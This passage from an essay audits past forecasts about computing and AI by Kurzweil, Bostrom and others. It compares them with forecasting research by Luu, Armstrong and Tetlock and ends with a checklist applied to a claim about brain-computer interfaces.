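| Bets on one technical route | Kurzweil: understanding every brain region by 2025; nanobots; genetic algorithms (1999). Bostrom, 1998: the brain's principles by 2012 | Missed; not yet due; missed; missed | Engineers succeeded by another route |

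Distance explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Kurzweil's short forecasts needed a quantity to double between three and five times, while the long ones needed about twenty doublings or more. Suppose an event needs *n* doublings, the forecaster allows *T* years for each, and each one really takes *T*′ years. The event then comes late by

delay = *n* × (*T*′ − *T*)

In late 2005, the brain-scale supercomputer was about five doublings away. Each doubling took about two months longer than Kurzweil's date allowed, so the machine arrived eleven months late. Brain-level computing for $1,000 was 22 doublings away in 2004. Each of those is taking about six months longer than his date allowed, so the $1,000 version will arrive about eleven years late. Even with an error of only two months per doubling, the delay would have been nearly four years.

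Bostrom's higher supercomputer target was also far off, at 16 or 17 doublings, but he used two growth rates, which gave him a ten-year window. Even the middle of that window, around the end of 2019, was within two years of the dates on which machines passed 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Long extrapolations sometimes hold even without a range. Brain data kept doubling about once a year, as Kurzweil predicted, but he expected the same of scan resolution, and nothing in his argument showed in advance which of the two would hold.

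A prediction written as a scene of daily life depends on a guess about people as well as a guess about technology. Luu gives an example from *Futurewise* (1998), by the British futurist Patrick Dixon. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread much faster than they had until then, but didn't see that they would make the extra lines pointless. Kurzweil's predictions about glasses and clothing failed in a similar way, when smartphones ended up doing what he had expected glasses and clothing to do.

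People inferred one ability from another long before Bostrom did it with language. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop proposed that ten people spend two months working on getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers' confidence came from what computers could already do. Machines were doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could manage, and nobody had reason to suspect that handling an ordinary English sentence would be harder.

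### Luu's explanation

Luu's explanation comes from comparing forecasters with good and bad records. Of the futurists on Wikipedia's list who made enough precise predictions to score, Dixon did best, with 10 percent right, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent. Luu also looked at people who had done better. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, and in 1990s memos Microsoft executives foresaw much of what the web would become.

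In Luu's account, poor forecasters apply a few big ideas to every subject, know each subject only superficially, and never study their failed predictions. Good forecasters know a subject in depth and judge their own record strictly. Luu chose the good forecasters from memory and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Caplan, one of them, fits the description only loosely, because he wins mainly by accepting bets that other people shouldn't have offered.

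The table supports the complaint about big ideas. Kurzweil applied the law of accelerating returns to chips, brain scans and medicine, and he sometimes rounded the data to fit it. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. According to Luu, the figures were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

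The claim that domain knowledge improves predictions holds up less well. Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a typewriter that took dictation, and predicted one by 1985. Few people knew more about speech recognition, and he was wrong by decades. Bostrom, a philosopher, extended a list of supercomputer speeds, and his forecast was closer than IBM's forecast for its own machine. Extending a good series of measurements takes little expertise, which helps more in noticing that a trend is about to break, as chip engineers did with Dennard scaling in the early 2000s.

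Kurzweil's failure to learn from errors is easier to document, because his 2024 sequel contains the evidence. He reports there that a dollar, after inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out about 18 years earlier, which is a doubling every sixteen months. His 2005 formula implied a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same period, twenty times more. His 2045 date also depended on the growth rate rising, but his new chart shows growth as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means the rate is no longer rising. He still concludes, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity."

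### Armstrong's scheme

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted a way to judge AI predictions before anyone knows the outcome. They sort them into four types:

- **timelines**, which give a date or an outcome;
- **scenarios**, which describe what follows if something happens;
- **plans**, which describe what someone could achieve by a particular method;
- **issues**, which are claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole.

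They then ask whether the prediction rests on a causal model, a trend with no known cause, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert. This is meant to make each prediction testable and to find how much of it depends on judgement. Kurzweil's hardware trend, for example, is measurable, but his claim that enough hardware leads to human-level AI within a few years is a judgement.

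They also separate "grind" from "insight". Grind covers goals that people can reach with enough work and money, and these are fairly predictable. Insight covers goals that need a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians using AI have since proved, though nobody in 2014 could have predicted when.

Most of the table fits this distinction. The speed of the fastest supercomputer and the volume of brain data grew through steady, well-funded work, and Kurzweil's forecasts for them were close. Understanding the brain needed new ideas, and every forecast about it that has come due was wrong. But Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law the ultimate example of grind, and Kurzweil was still far off on the price of computing. Steady work makes a trend likely to continue, but it doesn't determine how fast.

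It's hard to tell beforehand whether a problem needs a new insight or whether existing methods are nearly enough. Kurzweil recalls in his sequel that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a machine that could describe the contents of a picture was at least two decades away and would need another cycle of basic research. Google announced a program that could do it the next month. Poggio had thought the problem needed a new insight, when existing methods were nearly enough.

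The paper's other test is whether the forecaster's model would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. The broadest form of Kurzweil's law, which covers the evolution of life as well as technology, fails because an asteroid at a different time or a small industrial revolution in ancient Greece would have changed the dates. Armstrong and colleagues find the narrower law about computing much harder to break.

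This is a good check on whether a trend is more than a coincidence, but it can't show how fast the trend will go, so the price forecast that missed would have passed it. One of their examples, that Moore's law survived changes of technology "from transistors to GPUs", is also weak, because GPUs are made of transistors. The computing trend did continue through changes from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, but those all came before the period of Kurzweil's forecast.

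Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model deserves more attention than his personal judgement. The audit supports this for the direction of the trend, but his model predicted the rate less accurately than a straight line through the data available in 2005.

### What Tetlock found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run the largest tests of human forecasting. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes one that ran from 1987 to 2003, in which experts forecast political and economic events. Many did worse than chance, and simple rules that extended the recent trend in each case beat all of them. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who combine many small ideas and doubt their own abilities, did better than those he called "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea.

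Tetlock then entered a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. His team recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on events that were mostly between a month and a year away. Each year it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters", and about 70 percent of them stayed in that group the following year, so their success wasn't mainly luck. An hour of training improved accuracy in all four years. Trained forecasters could tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and only one principle, looking for a comparison class, was associated with significantly better forecasts. Looking for a comparison class means asking how often similar things have happened before.

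Tetlock's findings match Luu's on big ideas but differ on expertise. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts in the first study easily beat undergraduates, but that neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made experts more accurate. Luu thinks the two results are compatible, because Tetlock's best forecasters dug into the details of each question, much as specialists do. Luu also suggests that it is easier to predict whether computers will keep getting smaller than whether a revolution will start next spring, so specialists may see further ahead in technology than Tetlock's experts could in politics.

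Tetlock agrees with Luu that studying one's mistakes is valuable. He writes that a commitment to updating beliefs and improving oneself predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and found neither the data nor a definition of the trait. Tetlock's volunteers learned the outcome of most questions within a year, but someone who makes a prediction in 1999 about 2029 gets almost no such feedback. Armstrong and colleagues list quick feedback among the main conditions for good expert judgement.

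A newer tournament tested forecasts about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 169 experts and superforecasters who made predictions in 2022. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks (average) | 9.7% | 24.6% | It happened |
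| Probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ that machines would capture from the air in 2024, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The forecasters were too cautious about AI and too hopeful about green technology, so making all their forecasts more optimistic or more cautious would not have fixed their errors. Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still didn't beat the extended trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, the result supports the first row of the table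 and is a reason for caution about polls like the one in *Superintelligence*. On the AI questions, the experts polled had expected slower progress than actually occurred.

### Was Kurzweil right about 2029, or lucky?

As recently as 2022, many people thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was extreme. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI existed, and experts gave 9 percent. In his sequel, Kurzweil recalls that the Metaculus consensus was in the 2040s or 2050s when he was writing early drafts, reached 2029 in May 2022 and later came as early as 2026. The Metaculus consensus has since moved back into the 2030s, and the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 still expect AGI around 2050. Kurzweil's date is now ordinary among people who follow AI closely but early by academics' standards.

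The best argument that Kurzweil understood what he was predicting concerns neural networks. He writes that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early network called the Perceptron, told him that adding more layers would overcome its weaknesses. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing this. A 1969 book by the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown what a single-layer network couldn't do, and most of the funding for neural networks disappeared. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing a dollar buys rose 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, which made networks with a hundred layers practical. He tells this story with hindsight, but he predicted in 1999, when few AI researchers agreed, that neural networks would take over most computing.

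An accurate prediction may be luck, because people have offered so many dates. The AI timelines in Armstrong and Sotala's database, excluding those beyond 2100, have a standard deviation of 26 years. If such dates formed a bell curve centred on the true one, about 15 percent would fall within five years of it by chance. That is about 14 of 95 predictions, and at least one of them would probably come from someone famous.

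His argument for the year was also wrong about the price of computing and the source of the software. The date stayed plausible partly because companies spent billions of dollars on single machines, which he hadn't predicted.

Three kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Old methods on new machines.** Researchers could train the neural networks of the 1990s on today's hardware, and today's networks with 1990s amounts of computing. If the old methods do nearly as well on new machines, computing power was the main driver, as Kurzweil says. The Go program that reached AlphaGo's level with seven GPUs suggests that better methods also mattered a lot.
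- **What happens when budgets level off.** If AI then keeps improving at about the pace that chips get cheaper, his theory gains support. If progress slows sharply, spending had been hiding the slower fall in prices.
- **The order of arrival.** If his theory is sound, his software milestones should arrive in roughly the order he gave, with delays that grow steadily. A date that came true while the steps leading to it failed would look more like luck.

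The record so far suggests that he deserves more credit for the idea than for the year. He correctly saw that more computing would make old methods work, which was an unusual view. His date still looks possible in good part because his errors about prices and spending partly cancelled out.

### Limits of the comparison

The sample is only eight books, and two authors made most of the claims. Nearly all the long extrapolations are Kurzweil's, and the only successful range is Bostrom's, so the table can't separate the effect of a method from that of the person who used it. The books are also famous, and books are more likely to be famous if their bold claims later looked good. *The Singularity Is Near* might have fewer readers today if language models had failed.

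Several claims in the table depend on the same development. For example, the outcomes of most of Kurzweil's ten scenes for 2010 depended on the phones people carried, so that row contains far fewer than ten independent results.

Anyone who sorts these claims by type of reasoning already knows how they turned out, which could bias the sorting. For example, the price of computing is a single measured quantity, so someone could have put it in the first row, which would then look much worse. Counting doublings makes the choice less arbitrary, but we chose that rule after the outcomes were known. Armstrong and colleagues add that people remember their past forecasts as better than they were, which is a reason to rely on the printed words.

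Any comparison also leaves out the claims that nobody can score, which favours authors who were vague about their weakest ideas. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to call true or false. A good short-term record may be weak evidence of long-term accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100.

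### A checklist for a new book

These six questions turn the comparison into a quick test of any dated claim about AI:

1. What is the last day the words allow, and what observation would prove the claim false?
2. What measured quantity supports it, and how many doublings does it need?
3. Does it depend on one technical route, and does that route work anywhere today?
4. Does it need people to buy or wear something new?
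5. What would a forecaster predict by assuming no change, or by extending the current trend?
6. How did the author's earlier claims of the same kind turn out, and what did the author change afterwards?

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel contains a good claim for testing these ways of reasoning. He writes that during the coming decade simple brain–computer interfaces, which let the brain control a computer directly, will "impact daily life much like smartphones do today".

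The book came out in June 2024, so the most generous deadline is June 2034, though the end of 2029 is also arguable because his next predictions are for the 2030s. The audit's test for common use is one American adult in ten, or about 27 million people, which is much easier to meet than the nine in ten needed to match the smartphone strictly. Headsets that read brain signals from outside the skull count, but wristbands that read muscle signals don't.

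No trend in the number of users supports the claim. The book relies on the falling price of computing, which has little to do with the cost of surgery or the quality of a signal read through bone. Probably no more than a few hundred people have ever had an implant that lets them control a computer. Going from 300 users to 27 million by the deadline would take about 16 doublings, or one every five and a half months.

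Brain implants work for some paralysed patients, but they require an operation that few healthy people will want. Headsets avoid the operation but give a much weaker signal. The best argument for Kurzweil is that smartphones spread quickly, reaching about a quarter of American adults by 2010, three years after the first iPhone. But people already carried phones, whereas they would have to be persuaded to wear a headset.

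A forecaster who assumed either no change or ordinary growth in the number of users would expect the interfaces to stay in clinics. Kurzweil's record on wearable devices is poor, since his predictions for 2010 about glasses, clothing and virtual reality were all wrong. He graded them correct or essentially correct, so he had no reason to change his method. The claim is *not yet due*, and a fair estimate of its chances is below 5 percent.
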